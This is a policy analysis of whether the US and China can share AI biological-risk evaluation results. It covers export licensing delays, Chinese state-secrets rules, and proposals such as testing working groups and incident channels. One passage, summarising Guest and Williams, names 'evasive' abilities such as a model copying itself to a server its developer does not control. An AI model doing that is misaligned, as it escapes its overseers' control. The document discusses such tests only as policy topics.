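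Bucknall and colleagues worry about evaluations partly because good testers learn how to get the most out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is useful in testing, but it also made models much better at many ordinary tasks. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build it. RAND makes a related point about cyber tests, which a developer could use to train a model to attack. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out joint work on evaluations, but they would steer it toward subjects such as false or biased content. That advice is sensible for rivals in general, but it is of little use to two governments worried about Nipah virus.

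*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British and American government testers should give to a friendlier group, an international network of similar institutes that, as Brookings notes, does not include China.

| Thurnherr's group | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
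| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Detailed test methods; results shared after a model's release |
| "High trust", to keep from the network for now | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights |

Thurnherr would hold back results on unreleased models because a leak could help competing countries catch up and make AI companies lose trust in the testers. If that is right for a network of mostly friendly governments, the case for withholding results from Beijing is even stronger. But a warning is also most useful before release, when the other government still has time to prepare. Thurnherr lists consensus, trust and research capacity as the benefits of sharing but does not consider the value of an urgent warning, so the paper's categories fit routine exchanges better than emergencies.

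*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that American and Chinese experts in unofficial talks share technical details of tests for "evasive" abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer does not control, but not of tests for "offensive" ones, such as knowledge of how to build bioweapons. It also warns that the choice of topic can reveal information. If American experts keep raising AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese counterparts may infer that American models have become better at designing them. This matters less now that American developers publish biological test scores.

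These papers are not fully independent, because Thurnherr and Siddiqui both helped write the Bucknall paper. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled a different group for *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, made up of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks. They rated the value and feasibility of twelve topics, some of which came from *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Biosecurity controls on AI models and weapons risks from models had some of the highest combined scores.

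The former officials were more pessimistic than the safety specialists. They gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. China's 2021 rules on undisclosed flaws would hinder the work on software. The poll covered thirteen people, all reached through Kimmel's professional contacts and referrals, so it is a rough guide at best.

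In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing factual, technical information, not for exchanging intelligence or arguing over blame. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, and they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for the Chinese end. They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A bad test result for an unreleased model would probably not qualify, so the channel would need a wider definition to carry the one-line finding in this example.

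Testers from both countries already work together within narrow limits. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety in China, launched a working group of people who test models for biological risk, with members from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Members may discuss only lawfully public information, and only in general terms. The group's rules exclude exact prompts, unpublished test questions and ways around safeguards. They also exclude "technical data or technology", the terms the two sets of American export rules use for controlled information.

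The group can still do useful work. It plans to create a common template for reporting tests and to run an exercise in which members use the same published or hypothetical finding to decide whether to release a model. The exercise would show whether two laboratories disagree about the evidence or about how much danger to accept. If the San Francisco developer and the Beijing institute both used the template, each could at least see which details the other had left out.

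### Unequal permissions

The two sides cannot easily trade layer for layer, because the American developer can send its finding, scores and method immediately without asking anyone, while the Chinese institute has no layer it can clearly send on its own authority. If the Americans send their scores and get nothing back for two months, they may suspect bad faith when the institute is only waiting for a ministry to decide what Article 64 allows.

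China's leaders, however, have more freedom to share than an American president does. They could approve the release of any layer of the Chinese report under rules that the executive controls. An American president would have to report to Congress before licensing the anthrax passages, and could not send secret nuclear answers without a change in the law or a formal agreement. Chinese negotiators might therefore offer a full exchange that the Americans could not accept, and then complain that the United States was hiding something.

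Part of the difference comes from the choice of testers. A private Chinese company that does no classified work could probably send its own score, as the American developer can. But governments that want official confirmation will often have to deal with state institutes.

The two governments could avoid the problem by not treating the exchange as a trade. Brookings favors what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government shares what it thinks useful regardless of how the other responds. This suits warnings and testing practices, but it would not suit checking whether both sides were keeping a promise, because each government would then want as much access as it gave.

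### Approval times and model lifetimes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and published the system card for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on September 1. A licensing decision can take longer, because BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* allows 90 calendar days from registration. If BIS had registered an application for Fable 5's transcripts on the day of release and used the full 90 days, it would have answered after the Fable 5.1 card was published.

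The official average wait is shorter, but it rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to Zheng (2026) in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. In Zheng's survey for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, two-thirds of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had waited one to two years. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported an average wait of more than 180 days.

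Each survey had only 31 respondents, and frustrated exporters may have been more willing to respond. CSIS could not separate licenses for China from those for allies. Still, an application to send Beijing instructions for producing Nipah virus is unlikely to be decided quickly. A July letter to BIS, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff and cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely.

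The Chinese institute could wait even longer. If no list of state secrets clearly covers its report, it may need to wait 20 working days for a ruling on secrecy. An export license can take another 45 working days, for a total of 13 weeks. If a ministry designated the transcripts as important data and the institute applied for the security assessment alongside the license, the total would be more than 15 weeks. If the governments insisted on swapping reports on the same day, they would have to wait until both sides had approval.

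Delay is most harmful when the model is closed, meaning outsiders cannot download it. Results for a closed model are harder to replace, and they go out of date when the developer moves its users to a new version. A downloadable model stays in circulation for years, so an old report on it remains relevant, and the recipient can test the model without a report. The American finding and scores avoid most of this delay because they need no license.

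### Is law or policy the real limit?

The Nipah and anthrax example requires neither a new act of Congress nor a vote in China's legislature. The president can lift the bar on the anthrax passages by making a report, and the three Chinese agencies that wrote the rules on software flaws can amend them. On this view, leaders can agree to share results under the existing laws, although those laws give them a reason to refuse.

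American export rules have already changed with diplomacy. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on certain blacklists, then suspended the rule a month later, after trade talks between Trump and Xi. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) calls export controls used this way a "diplomatic bargaining chip". The suspension is good evidence that an administration can relax its own rules quickly, but a permission that depends on trade talks can be withdrawn just as quickly.

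Politics can also stop an exchange that no law forbids. Brookings reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, apparently before the Commerce Department had restricted any of the company's models. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

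One argument for the opposite view is that statutes protect some secrets even from a president's order. If the two tests had covered nuclear weapons, no such order could have released the secret answers. For a biological test, the better argument is that the people who handle the files have reason to withhold them. Even if a leader approves an exchange, an engineer, a company lawyer or an institute director has to decide whether a given page of a transcript is covered. That person may face prison for sending the wrong page but usually faces no penalty for withholding one.

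Vague rules make refusal more likely. WilmerHale says the ambiguity of "state secrets" gives the Chinese government discretion over whom to prosecute. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says people who review documents for secrets tend to err on the side of caution, because officials might later designate something a state secret. The newsletter Geopolitechs disagrees that the 2024 revision raised the risk for foreign businesses and sees it mostly as a clarification, but even if that is right, the older ambiguity remains.

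American exporters have trouble getting clear answers too. In Zheng's survey, 57 percent of companies complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers, and 48 percent complained of unclear interpretations of policy. A developer that wanted to confirm its scores needed no license might wait weeks for a reply or decide not to ask.

The NTI working group is more cautious than American export law requires. That law would let a member share an unpublished test score, because a score is not controlled information, but the group's rules forbid it. Fear of the law may be one reason. Companies also want to protect their secrets, and biosecurity experts worry about helping attackers, so the group's caution does not prove that the law is what stops its members from sharing.

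For biological tests, policy seems to be the main limit on whether an exchange happens, because leaders who wanted one could remove nearly every legal bar themselves. The law has more influence over what the staff then send. If the two presidents agreed only to "share test results", the developer's lawyers and the institute's director would have to guess which layers the presidents meant, and both would probably send as little as possible.
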